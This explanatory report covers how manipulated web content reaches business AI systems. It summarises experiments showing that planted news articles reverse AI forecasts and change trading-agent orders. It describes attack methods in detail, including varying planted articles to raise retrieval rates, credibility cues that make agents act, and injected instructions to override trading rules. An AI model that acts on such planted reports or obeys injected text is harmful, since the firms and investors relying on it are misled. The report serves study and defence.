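# Manipulated web data in business AI: how it distorts market intelligence, pricing and forecasting, and how firms verify sources

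## How web content reaches business AI systems and where it can be altered

Many firms use AI systems that collect web content to work out, for example, what a competitor charges, how many units a product will sell next month, or whether a share price will rise. These systems increasingly rely on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, like the ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People outside the firm write the web content, and some of them stand to gain by falsifying it. Upstream manipulation means deliberately changing web content before a firm's AI system collects it, without breaking into the firm. Planted content is the text, figures or pages that somebody makes or alters for that purpose. The firm's security logs record nothing unusual, because the system is working as designed.

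### From a web page to a decision

Take two items: the price on a competitor's product page, and a news report about a supplier.

A competitor controls its own page and can show any price there, for an hour or for a month. It can also serve one version of the page to customers and another to automated visitors. News reports can come from many more sources. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) points out that news search services index edited newspapers but also paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets, through which anyone can publish. Members of the public can also add user-generated content directly to some pages, for example by editing a Wikipedia article or commenting on a Reddit post. Many ordinary pages accept comments too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages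 sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. A firm that collects web pages sees almost none of this activity and usually has no record of who wrote each part.

The next step is collection. A firm can run its own crawler (a program that automatically visits web pages and saves copies), subscribe to a news feed, or buy finished tables from a vendor that did the crawling. According to *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), news crawlers and commercial news services take in tens of thousands of domains with no vetting. Each article arrives with labels such as a publisher and a date, which whoever made the page can fill in. Lu and Zhang assembled 17.4 million articles that Common Crawl had gathered between June 2024 and September 2025, and the articles' stated dates ran from 1995 to 2029. Lu and Zhang used the time of the crawl instead.

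A firm with its own crawler can at least record which address it contacted and when, whereas a firm that buys data from a vendor sees only what the vendor passes on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, warns that data collected by a third party may be wrong by accident or through malice. A table of prices looks the same in either case. Collected data also has gaps, because many sites restrict crawlers with a robots.txt file (a list of rules for automated visitors), traffic limits or legal terms. A manipulator's site will let every crawler in, so its content may make up a larger share of the collected data than of the web itself.

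The collected price then becomes a row in a table, with a product, a seller and a time. The news report becomes a set of short passages in a searchable archive. Normally only the firm and its suppliers can write to these stores, and the firm has more visibility at this stage than at any other. It can log where each record came from and store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data that no longer matches if the data changes. A matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since collection, so a false price that the crawler copied accurately will still pass the check.

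Some systems keep no archive and instead search the live web through a search company's service. The firm doesn't own the index (the searchable collection), so it can see which results came back but cannot inspect, divide or clean the index itself. Zhang and Stadie stress this point because it determines which defences a firm can use.

Finally, the model receives the material and produces an output that the business acts on. In the forecasting design that Lu and Zhang tested, the model writes search queries, and a search tool returns articles from before the forecast date. The model rates each article for relevance, summarises the most relevant, and makes several forecasts, and the system reports the median. The trading agent in Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) takes in a day's prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, along with text from news and social media.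 It returns an order to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to close the position. In principle the firm can inspect everything at this stage, including the model's written reasons, but an agent that trades on its own has often acted before anyone looks. The decision can also become web content. When a retailer changes its price, competitors' crawlers can collect the new price from its product page.

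### Retrieval and training

Web content can influence a model in two ways, which differ in how quickly planted content takes effect and whether anyone can find it afterwards.

Retrieval means searching for documents when someone asks a question and placing them in the model's input. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe the usual system as a store of documents, a retriever and a generator. The retriever converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the closest matches. The generator, a language model, then writes an answer with those passages in its input. The model itself doesn't change, so an article published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon, once a crawler or search service has picked it up. The article's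 direct influence ends when someone removes it from the store. If the firm kept a log of retrieved passages, an analyst can trace a strange forecast back to the page behind it.

How easily an outsider can add content to the store varies a lot. Zhang and colleagues contrast the curated collection, where the owner knows the sources in advance and few people can add to it, with the research agent, an AI system that runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. The research agent draws on whatever the live web returns. It may issue dozens of searches for one question, and nobody outside can predict their exact wording. This unpredictability offers less protection than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues found that searches on the same topic tend to return the same few public pages.

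Training happens earlier, usually at another company. A developer feeds a model an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Planted content can affect the released model only if a crawler saves the page, the page passes the developer's filters and enters a training run, and the developer releases the result. That normally takes months. Afterwards, nobody can point to a passage as the source, because whatever the page contributed is spread across the parameters. Anand (2026) writes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred malicious files easily escape notice in such large, varied collections, and that their effect can persist indefinitely. A firm that rents a language model generally sees neither the training text nor the filtering.

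The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has separate terms for the two routes. It uses "training data control" when an attacker inserts or modifies training samples, and "resource control" when an attacker modifies documents or web pages that a model will take in while running. The delay of months is typical only of large language models. If a retailer retrains its own small demand model every week on scraped prices, a false price would enter the model within the week. In the real poisoning incidents that NIST lists, which involved a chatbot, spam filters and malware detection, the attackers relied on this kind of continuous updating.

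Retrieval is the more immediate worry for a firm that tracks prices and news, because yesterday's price is not in any language model's training data and the system has to fetch it.

### False evidence, hidden instructions and accidents

Prompt injection means hiding instructions to the model in content it reads. For example, a web page might contain text, perhaps invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI system how to rate a supplier. If the page instead carries an invented report that the supplier's factory has closed, it is false evidence. Wang and Saxena call prompt injection an attack on the "control plane", meaning the model's instructions, and false evidence an attack on the "data plane", meaning the information the model is supposed to act on.

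People often treat planted instructions and false reports as one problem, and a firm that does so may buy the wrong protection. Software that scans for instructions will not catch a false report, because the report contains none. The fabricated articles that Zhang and Stadie used contained neither a command to the model nor a forecast. A model that follows its owner's instructions perfectly is still exposed, because its owner told it to take account of the news. Wang and Saxena argue that nobody can distinguish a fabricated report from a genuine scoop of the same form by examining the text alone. They argue that doing so requires either provenance (a checkable record of who published an item, when, and whether it has changed since) or information about the state of the agent's own market.

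Data can also be wrong by accident. Prices go stale, vendors deliver the same record twice with small formatting differences, and a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres without telling anyone. AI systems can also mistake jokes for fact. Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue in pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit that was almost certainly not written for an AI system. As a rule of thumb, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that gradual change in a system's performance more likely reflects drift, the ageing of a model as the world changes, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely reflects an attack.

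This rule is unreliable because abrupt changes can be innocent and manipulation can be gradual. A switch of units causes an abrupt change, and the same guidance lists it as a cause of drift. A competitor's flash sale also changes prices abruptly, but the new prices are real. A manipulator, meanwhile, could alter a figure slightly each week. An attack differs from an accident in being intentional, which the data doesn't show. Intent matters in practice because an attacker, unlike a broken data feed, may try something else after the firm fixes the first problem.

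### Who has a motive

Rivals may want a firm to misread their prices or plans. Sellers want AI systems to recommend their products, and an industry now helps them through generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of GEO is normal marketing, and there is no sharp line between a flattering page and a planted one. Market manipulators can profit from trading decisions that they cause and can therefore predict. Propagandists care more about politics than business, but they try to shape the same news that companies use to forecast tariffs or elections.

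Some opponents of AI scraping, the automated copying of websites for AI use, want to corrupt the data that AI systems collect. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a project that asks site owners to feed crawlers corrupted data. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. Some site owners don't object to AI in general and only want to keep scrapers off their pages. Most of them can block crawlers, though they can also use the corrupted data.

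Anand distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen output, from non-targeted ones, which damage a model's general performance. The distinction fits these groups fairly well. Poison Fountain is non-targeted and its material is faulty code meant for training, so a firm that tracks competitors' prices has little direct reason to fear it. Rivals, sellers and market manipulators want a particular conclusion, so they will put their content where a system researching the subject is likely to find it.

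### How often planted content changes an output

A planted page does nothing if the system never retrieves it. And some outputs change for no reason at all, because language models contain an element of chance and can answer the same question differently on two occasions. One formula holds these facts together:

overall rate of changed outputs = exposure × change rate when exposed + (1 − exposure) × noise floor

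Exposure is the share of runs in which planted content enters the model's input. The change rate when exposed is the share of those runs in which the output differs from the output produced without it. The noise floor is how often the output changes when the input contains no planted content.

For one common type of retriever, Zhang and Stadie measured an exposure of about 15%, a change rate of 76% when the model had the article, and a floor of 20%. The exposed runs contribute 0.15 × 0.76, or about 11 percentage points. The unexposed runs contribute 0.85 × 0.20, or 17 points. The total is 28%, and more than half of it comes from runs in which the model never saw the article. Subtracting the floor from both sides of the formula gives the part that the planted article caused:

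effect of the planted content = exposure × (change rate when exposed − noise floor)

Here that is 0.15 × 0.56, about 8 points. Someone who quoted the 76% as the risk to the firm would overstate it ninefold.

The definition of a change depends on the task. For forecasts, the usual measure is the reversal rate, the share of forecasts initially opposing the attacker's direction that switch to it. Wang and Saxena count any change in a trade's direction or size. Zhang and colleagues count reports that mention the name the attacker is promoting. In their experiments, no report mentioned the name without exposure, so the floor is zero and the formula reduces to exposure times the mention rate when exposed.

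The terms are not independent, because a system that runs many searches is more likely to find the planted page but also reads more genuine text alongside it, which can lower the change rate. The floor also depends on how researchers measure it. Lu and Zhang ran the same system twice without any planted article and found that 12% of forecasts switched sides. Zhang and Stadie took their 20% from runs in which the retriever missed the article, and the questions where that happens may not be typical.

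### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of the numbers come from two kinds of controlled experiment. In a forced test, researchers place the planted article directly in the model's input, so exposure is 100%. The result shows how the article affects the model's output, but not how often the model would retrieve such an article. In an own-retrieval test, researchers add the article to an archive and let the system search as usual, which also measures exposure. Good experiments include a control with a genuine or neutral article, because any new document can change a forecast.

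Tests in which the AI system does its own retrieval are limited by the size of the archive it searches. Zhang and Stadie's archives held between 2,867 and 4,521 passages each. A planted article competes with far more material on the live web, so exposure there could be much lower. Researchers can't easily check this, because they would have to publish falsehoods where anyone could read them. Zhang and colleagues instead altered search results before they reached the agent. This method works for open systems but not for commercial products that search on the vendor's own servers. For those products, they counted how many citations lead to pages the public can edit. Such counts show that a live system is open to manipulation, but not that anyone has manipulated it.

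Recorded cases show that someone has altered web data at a particular stage on its way to a business AI system, and sometimes who did it and why. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the attempts that failed or the successes that went unnoticed. Surveys cover more firms, but a firm can report only the manipulation it has detected.

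## Experiments on forecasting systems given planted news

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how far planted news can move an AI forecast. Lu and Zhang tested small open models in September, and Zhang and Stadie tested commercial models in November, along with rebuilt versions of two leading forecasting systems. In both studies, the attacker can only publish articles. They cannot see the model or its searches, and they never learn whether an article worked.

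The systems tested in these experiments take a question about the future, such as whether a share will rise over the next five days, search the news, and return a number. Turning off the search would remove the risk from planted news, but also much of the systems' skill. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The researchers ran it on prediction-market questions that were still open, and 64 of the markets soon closed. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it.

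AI forecasting systems are now very good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, on the institute's public test of AI forecasting. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Firms have good reason to use such systems, and the better ones use a lot of news.

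### How Zhang and Stadie set up their test

Zhang and Stadie wrote 183 questions on shares, each about the return on a named share over one or five days, its return after an economic event, or the gap between two shares' returns. They added 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases, taken from ForecastBench and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. They decided in advance which direction the attacker wanted for each question. For the prediction-market questions, this was usually the less likely outcome according to the market price.

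All the questions concerned dates in 2026 that had already passed, so the outcomes were on the web. Search services can restrict results by date, but later information still gets through. When Alur and colleagues asked one service about Tapestry's shares as of July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. Zhang and Stadie therefore used nine fixed archives of genuine news, each covering the two weeks before a forecast date, and deleted passages that revealed later outcomes. To check that the models had not memorized events from the period, they also asked them about some 20 dated events from 2026 without access to news, and every model answered "unknown" each time.

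A language model that was not being tested wrote one planted article per question. Articles about shares report an invented event but give no price or forecast, so the forecasting model has to draw its own conclusion. Articles for prediction markets may include figures and invented quotations but may not state the outcome. Zhang and Stadie searched the web to check that nothing similar had really happened, and a person read every article. They also dropped share articles that did not move a separate screening model in the intended direction. Their results therefore apply to competent planted articles, and careless ones would presumably have less effect.

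Zhang and Stadie placed five models from five companies inside eight forecasting systems. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. Five of the systems make a single forecast from a handful of passages and differ mainly in how they search. A sixth runs one of those designs eight times and reports the median, and the last two are much larger.

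One of these is a rebuilt AIA Forecaster. Ten agents (separate runs of a language model that choose their own searches) each search up to six times and make a forecast. A supervisor, also a language model, reads the ten forecasts, looks for disagreements, searches up to three more times, and may replace the agents' average with its own forecast. The other system is a rebuilt version of xAI's entry to ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI simply gave its Grok model the question and some tools, including web search, and averaged eight forecasts. Both rebuilt systems search the frozen archive instead of the web.

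Zhang and Stadie ran own-retrieval tests, in which the system had to find the planted article itself, and forced tests, in which they supplied it. In the forced test of the simpler systems, they put the article at the top of the model's input, above the four genuine passages that ranked highest for the question. For the two large systems, they made it the first result in each agent's first search and in the supervisor's first search.

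Two controls help interpret the forced results. The first reruns the system without any planted article, because a forecast of +0.1% can easily become −0.1% by chance. This reversed 17% of the share forecasts that had opposed the attacker's direction. The second replaces the planted article with a genuine one that the system had not retrieved, to show how much any fresh, relevant news would change the forecasts.

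### What happens once a model reads the article

In the forced test, the planted article reversed 82% of share forecasts and 74% of prediction-market forecasts that had opposed the attacker's position. Forecasts that already agreed with the attacker stayed that way in at least 90% of cases. Reversal rates were high for every model. On shares, they ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On prediction markets, all four models tested fell between 73% and 77%.

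The subject of the forecast made more difference, with political forecasts reversing in 88% of cases, economic ones in 83% and sports ones in only 51%. Zhang and Stadie don't explain the gap. Perhaps a single report changes the likely result of a match between two well-documented teams less than that of a vote or a data release.

Zhang and Stadie counted any change of decision for this comparison, because no attacker is using the genuine article to push the forecast in a particular direction. A decision on a share is up, down or too small to act on. The planted article changed 64% of decisions about shares and 52% of those on prediction markets, while the genuine article changed 22% and 17%. So roughly a third of the effect comes from adding any new document, and the rest from the invented claim. The planted article also moved share forecasts further, by a median of 1.0 percentage point,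 compared with 0.2 for the genuine article.

The models' written explanations show that their forecasts depended directly on the invented event. In 95% of forecasts by one of the simpler systems, the explanation gave the event as the reason for the number. Only 6% of the explanations questioned whether the event was real, even though the instructions warned that the evidence might be unreliable and should be weighed critically. The models could not have checked much anyway, because they had only five passages of text and a date, whereas a human analyst who doubted a report could telephone the company. When Zhang and Stadie showed the models passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated, the models labelled 98% of the planted articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine news.

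The effect was weaker for forecasts further ahead. Zhang and Stadie asked the systems to forecast the direction of 37 shares from ForecastBench over 7 and 30 days. In the forced test, one article reversed 72% of the simpler systems' opposing forecasts at 7 days and 54% at 30. The reversal rate fell from 53% to 38% for the rebuilt AIA Forecaster and from 95% to 39% for the rebuilt Grok system. Every comparison showed a drop, but only the Grok system's was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. One event probably accounts for less of a month's price movement than of a week's. If the same holds for other quantities, a price set for tomorrow is more at risk than a sales plan for next quarter, but neither study tested sales or demand.

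### How often the systems find the article

The forced results are close to an upper limit, because a system usually has to find the planted article first. Four of the five simpler designs retrieved it in only 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, a hybrid retriever, did so in 15%. It searches by both meaning and keywords, then uses a second model to re-rank the best candidates. These extra steps favour an article about exactly the company and event in question. Zhang and Stadie describe the hybrid as the common choice in business systems. Its retrieval rate ranged from 7% to 29% across archives, depending on what else was in the news.

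The earlier worked example used the hybrid retriever, and the article caused about 8 percentage points of the overall rate of 28%. If exposure were 3% instead of 15% and the other numbers stayed the same, the article would cause less than 2 points. An attack using one article would usually fail against a firm with a simple retriever.

The large systems are much more exposed to planted news than the hybrid retriever. In runs on shares, at least one of the ten AIA agents found the article 88% of the time, and at least one of the eight Grok forecasts did 90% of the time. The hybrid retriever found it in 17% of runs on the same questions. The large systems are more exposed because they use many agents that phrase their searches differently and together find what one search would miss, which also makes these systems good at forecasting.

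An attacker can gain more exposure by varying the planted articles than by rewriting a single one. Adding seven rewritten copies of the same article raised the hybrid's exposure only from 21% to 28%, because the copies compete in the same search. Four articles that covered the invented event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%.

The results for the main systems are below. The single-search results are for the hybrid design, except in the forced test on shares, where the figure pools all five simple designs. The single search and the AIA Forecaster used the three cheaper models (Gemini, GPT and GLM), and the single search also used Grok 4.20 on prediction markets. The Grok system used Grok 4.20 throughout.

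| Questions | System | Reversal, forced test | Runs that found the article | Reversal, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Single search | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| Shares | AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Shares | Grok system, rebuilt | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | Single search | 51% | 23% | 16% |
| Sports | AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 31% | 88% | 22% |
| Sports | Grok system, rebuilt | 33% | 85% | 26% |
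| Politics | Single search | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| Politics | AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Politics | Grok system, rebuilt | 77% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | Single search | 83% | 28% | 30% |
| Economic releases | AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 62% | 89% | 46% |
| Economic releases | Grok system, rebuilt | 69% | 83% | 57% |

On shares, the single search and the AIA Forecaster both end up at 33%. Most of the single search's reversals are due to chance because it rarely found the article, whereas the AIA Forecaster nearly always found it, and the article caused most of its reversals.

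When the Grok system ran its own searches, its measured reversal rate on shares was 41%. Multiplying the share of runs in which it found the planted article (90%) by its reversal rate once exposed (93%) would give 84%. The likely explanation for the gap is that exposure is weaker in the own-search test. In the forced test, all eight forecasts begin with the article at the top of the search results. In the own-search test, a run counts as exposed if the article appears in the results for just one of the eight, and one altered forecast doesn't move an average of eight very far. On politics, the same multiplication gives 75% (0.97 × 0.77), close to the measured 74%, which suggests that the article appeared in the results for most of the eight forecasts. A firm assessing a large system should therefore ask how many agents read the planted article, because the 90% figure alone makes share forecasts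 look more vulnerable than they were.

Averaging across agents helped only a little. With the three cheaper models, the planted passage changed the decision in 60% of forced cases for a single search, 39% for an individual AIA agent, and 34% for the whole AIA system. Most of the improvement came within each agent, which read about 22 passages before forecasting, so the planted one carried less weight. Combining ten agents lowered the rate by only five more percentage points, because averaging cancels independent errors and these agents had all read the same false report.

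The choice of model mattered more. With Grok 4.20, the rebuilt AIA Forecaster reversed 96% of opposing forecasts in the forced test, the Grok system reversed 93%, and a single call to the model reversed 97%. With the cheaper models, the two large systems reversed 54% and 60%. A firm that buys a forecasting product without knowing which model it uses cannot tell which of these results applies.

### Why average accuracy hides the harm

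An attack may not make a firm's forecasts less accurate, so the firm could fail to notice it. In Zhang and Stadie's forced test on shares, the systems predicted the direction correctly 48% of the time without planted articles and 52% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

Average accuracy changed little because two large changes cancelled out. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% on the 87 questions where the attacker's direction turned out wrong, and rose from 46% to 86% on the 96 where it turned out right. The attacker writes before the outcome is known and is right about half the time, so after the attack the forecasts are also right about half the time. The ForecastBench questions showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 51% to 27% when the article was wrong, rising from 58% to 88% when it was right, and hardly changing overall.

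When a firm trades on manipulated forecasts, the attacker is choosing its positions. If the attacker bought the shares beforehand, the firm's buying may raise the price enough for the attacker to profit, whether or not the forecast comes true.

The result depends on the systems having had no forecasting skill even without the attack. Predicting whether a share will go up or down this week is close to tossing a coin, and the unattacked systems did no better than chance. Harm is hardest to detect when forecasts are already this poor. If a system can predict something well, such as which products sell in December, an attacker who pushes its forecasts the wrong way should lower its average accuracy, and ordinary monitoring could detect the drop.

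### Contradictory articles and a supervisor's doubts

Someone who can't predict an outcome may still want to make a competitor's forecasts useless. Zhang and Stadie tested this kind of attack by giving the models two planted articles that pointed in opposite directions. A cautious forecaster who gave both equal weight would end up near zero and, in any case, less sure than before.

The models forecast larger changes after reading planted articles, even when the articles contradicted each other. On the 41 questions tested, 68% of the original forecasts were too small to act on (for a five-day return, less than 1.5 percentage points either way). That share fell to 30% with one planted article and 31% with two contradictory ones. The median forecast was almost twice its original size. However, adding the contradictory article cost the attacker control of the forecast's direction, which matched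 the first article in 44% of cases, down from 86%.

In one case, the model originally forecast a five-day return of +0.6% for the chip maker Texas Instruments. Zhang and Stadie then added invented articles about a supply deal and an antitrust lawsuit. With the deal listed first, the model predicted +4.0%, and its output described the lawsuit as small relative to the company's market value. With the lawsuit first, it predicted −6.5% and described the lawsuit as the dominant evidence. This case is extreme. On average, an article's position changed how often the forecast followed it by only about 9 percentage points, and the articles' content mattered more.

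The models mentioned the contradiction in 83% of their explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. This may be partly because ordinary news gives little reason to expect a large move in either direction, whereas a huge contract or a huge lawsuit does. Once the model has decided which of the two matters more, it predicts a large move.

Zhang and Stadie's prompt may also have contributed. They instructed the model never to refuse a numeric answer, and the answer format allowed one number and a direction but not a range, though the model could still have answered "flat". Asking for a range or letting the model decline might produce more cautious answers, but nobody has tested that on these articles.

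When several agents' forecasts were combined, they partly cancelled out because different agents followed different articles. In the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, 61% of forecasts were too small to act on when both articles were present, compared with 76% when there was no planted article.

The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor that examines disagreements and checks facts. In 29% of the attacked runs, the supervisor's written reasoning mentioned that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. These doubts had no effect on the forecast, because the supervisor's number replaces the agents' average only when the supervisor rates its own confidence as high, which happened in 10 of 300 forced runs.

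Alur and colleagues had a good reason to discard the supervisor's less confident answers. When they let a language model combine ten forecasts freely, the result was less accurate than a simple average because the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions. A supervisor that could search beat the average when the system used only its high-confidence answers. But the supervisor can rarely be highly confident that a single unconfirmed report is false. It may find that nobody else has covered the event, but most real scoops also have no other coverage in their first hour.

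When the supervisor overrode the average, it usually made the forecast worse. In the own-search test it did so in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the planted article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches, which were meant to settle disagreements, had returned the article.

### Small models and larger numbers of articles

Lu and Zhang studied how the effect grows as an attacker publishes more. They used 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes, most of them from Polymarket, and the archive of 17.4 million articles described earlier. For each question the system could retrieve only articles from the 60 days before the forecast date. The models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, are small enough to run on one graphics card.

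One planted article arguing for "yes" moved 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Three articles reversed 70%, five reversed 74%, and ten reversed 89%. The average probability rose by 13 percentage points with one article and by 27 with ten. In one case Lu and Zhang describe, five articles raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%, though it did not become insolvent.

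Some of this would have happened with honest articles, since 30% of forecasts moved above 50% when Lu and Zhang instead added five balanced articles on the same subject. The slant of the planted articles accounts for the other 44 points of the 74%. The balanced control always used five articles, so the 56% cannot be adjusted in the same way, but it is far above the 12% of forecasts that switched when re-run unchanged.

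The high control figure reflects a weakness of these small models. The more documents they read, the more likely they judged any event to be, almost regardless of content. The average forecast was 20% with no documents and 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. The standard Qwen system had a Brier score of 0.250, no better than always answering 50%. Always answering 15% would have scored a better 0.127, so a firm would be unwise to rely on such a forecaster even if nobody were attacking it.

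The effect of planted articles on average accuracy depended on which answer they supported. Most correct answers were "no", so five articles arguing for "yes" worsened the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451, while five arguing for "no" improved it to 0.217. An attacker who pushes a forecaster towards the likelier outcome can therefore make it look more accurate, and a firm that judges its data sources by results would see no sign of a problem.

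In Lu and Zhang's most surprising result, stricter relevance filtering made forecasts more accurate when no articles were planted, but also easier to manipulate. Their system has the model rate each retrieved article for relevance from 1 to 6 and keeps the best. The standard version keeps up to ten articles rated 4 or higher, and the stricter version keeps up to five rated 5 or higher. With no planted articles, the stricter version had a Brier score of 0.184. Five planted articles raised its forecasts by 22 percentage points more than balanced articles did, compared with 18 for the standard version.

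The reason is that the planted articles were written for the question, which made them extremely relevant. The model gave them an average relevance rating of 5.8, against 3.4 for genuine articles, but this rating does not measure whether an article is true. A stricter threshold therefore removes mostly genuine news. Planted articles took about four of the ten places in the standard version and nearly four of the five in the stricter version.

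The comparison doesn't fully isolate the filter's effect, because the stricter version also instructed the model to consider how often such events happen in general and to be sceptical of speculative or single-source reports. These instructions should have made the model harder to manipulate, so the effect of the filter alone may be larger than the measured difference. The result also shows that a general instruction to be sceptical achieves little when several articles agree with one another.

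### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that a model usually follows a planted article once it has read it. They agree even though they used models of very different sizes, questions from different years, and articles by different authors. Articles written by Qwen also changed Hermes's forecasts, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model a firm uses. Changing the publisher's name on the article made no difference in Lu and Zhang's test.

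The two studies differ sharply on how easily a system finds a planted article. Lu and Zhang's system retrieved 84% of the planted articles from an enormous archive. Zhang and Stadie's simple retrievers found theirs in 2% to 4% of runs, even though their archives held only a few thousand passages, which one would expect to make planted articles easier to find.

Part of the difference is that Lu and Zhang's system searches with six queries and retrieves 20 articles, while most of Zhang and Stadie's simple designs keep five passages. Competition from genuine news probably matters too. Zhang and Stadie's archives for shares consist of financial news, so a planted article about a company competes with many genuine passages about it. When they asked whether a price would pass a certain level, a subject with plenty of genuine reports, the hybrid retriever found the planted article in only 5% of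 cases. Many of Lu and Zhang's questions were about obscure matters with little genuine coverage. If competition is the explanation, the amount of genuine news on the exact point matters more than the total size of the archive, and a firm asking about a small private supplier is more exposed than one asking about a large listed company.

The studies also seem to disagree about how much the number of planted articles matters. Planting more articles had a much greater effect in Lu and Zhang's experiment, while extra copies barely helped Zhang and Stadie's attacker. However, Lu and Zhang's articles came in eight journalistic styles, from breaking news to expert commentary, so they were more like Zhang and Stadie's articles from different angles than their copies. The small models' tendency to raise the probability with every additional document would also increase the effect of planting more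 articles.

Neither study put anything on the live web, so the exposure figures for the large systems are especially uncertain. Each AIA agent reads about 22 passages, so ten agents could read up to 220 of the archive's roughly 3,000, or 7%. That is a larger share than any system reads of the web, but the web has many more places to plant an article, and an attacker there can keep publishing.

The rebuilt systems also lack parts of the originals. The original AIA Forecaster uses a commercial search provider and, in some tests, Bridgewater's own collection of what Alur and colleagues call high-quality news. A planted article might never enter that collection. The original Grok system can search posts on X, which could provide a correction or more planted content. Stadie helped design the original AIA Forecaster, but he and Zhang worked from the published description and had to choose some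 settings themselves.

The planted articles were not especially sophisticated. Lu and Zhang's small model sometimes produced reports that were impossible on their date, such as a team's full-season record before the season had begun. Zhang and Stadie did not tune their articles against any particular system. A patient attacker could probably do better than either study, though someone at the firm could still catch a fake by reading the article and calling the company it described.

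## Experiments on trading and pricing agents

A person can check a forecast before anyone acts on it, but a trading or pricing agent turns what it reads directly into an order or a price. Most experiments on such agents give them planted text, so they don't measure how often an agent would come across it on its own.

Attacks on the data used by trading models predate agents built on language models. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, showed that tiny changes to minute-by-minute share prices, worked out in advance, could mislead three price-prediction models. Their attacker needs control of the price feed, for example as a dishonest broker. A year later, other researchers attacked prediction models that read social media. In their simulation, altered posts cost an investor $3,200 of $10,000 over two years, according to the University of Illinois (2022).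 IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* notes that this attacker needs no access to the investor's model or data. Despite that title, the researchers stressed that they were attacking traders' predictions and not the share price.

### Fake news and a single trade

Wang and Saxena's attacker could only post text in public. Their trading agent makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions to follow price trends. They argue that private investors would choose a model like this because news goes stale within minutes and the agent has to run cheaply on many stocks. Across all tests, the agent made about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks.

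Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success. When they re-ran the agent 150 times with nothing planted, no decision changed, so the noise floor is zero, unlike in the forecasting experiments.

False information changed 62% of decisions and injected instructions changed 14%, probably because an instruction to ignore the trading rules conflicts with those rules, whereas a false report doesn't. A single invented fact, such as the arrest of a chief executive, changed the most decisions, 79%. A fake panel of technical indicators (figures that traders calculate from past prices) changed 65%, and several sources that appeared to agree changed 62%. A one-sided selection of indicators changed 53%, and vague talk about the market's mood changed 51%.

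The two categories overlap a little, because the texts with one-sided indicators also told the agent to decide on those indicators alone, which is partly an instruction. Without those texts, the average for false information would be 64%, so the overlap doesn't explain the gap.

More seriously, Wang and Saxena had no control with a neutral or genuine news item. Zhang and Stadie's genuine articles changed some forecasts too, so part of the 62% may come from adding any text at all. However, the planted text in these runs was labeled as adversarial, which probably made the agent more cautious than it would be in practice.

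### Credibility cues

In one test, the wording of a report about a chief executive's arrest mattered more than its claim. When Wang and Saxena removed the named source, the report's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and removing the urgent wording had the same effect. Adding a warning that the report was unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. The agent seems to have treated the named source and urgent wording as evidence that the report was true. Genuine breaking news contains the same cues, so a firm can't simply filter them out.

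However, the test covered only one stock, with five runs for each version of the report. The runs used a setting that makes the model give nearly the same answer every time, so the fall from 100% to 0% is close to a single observation.

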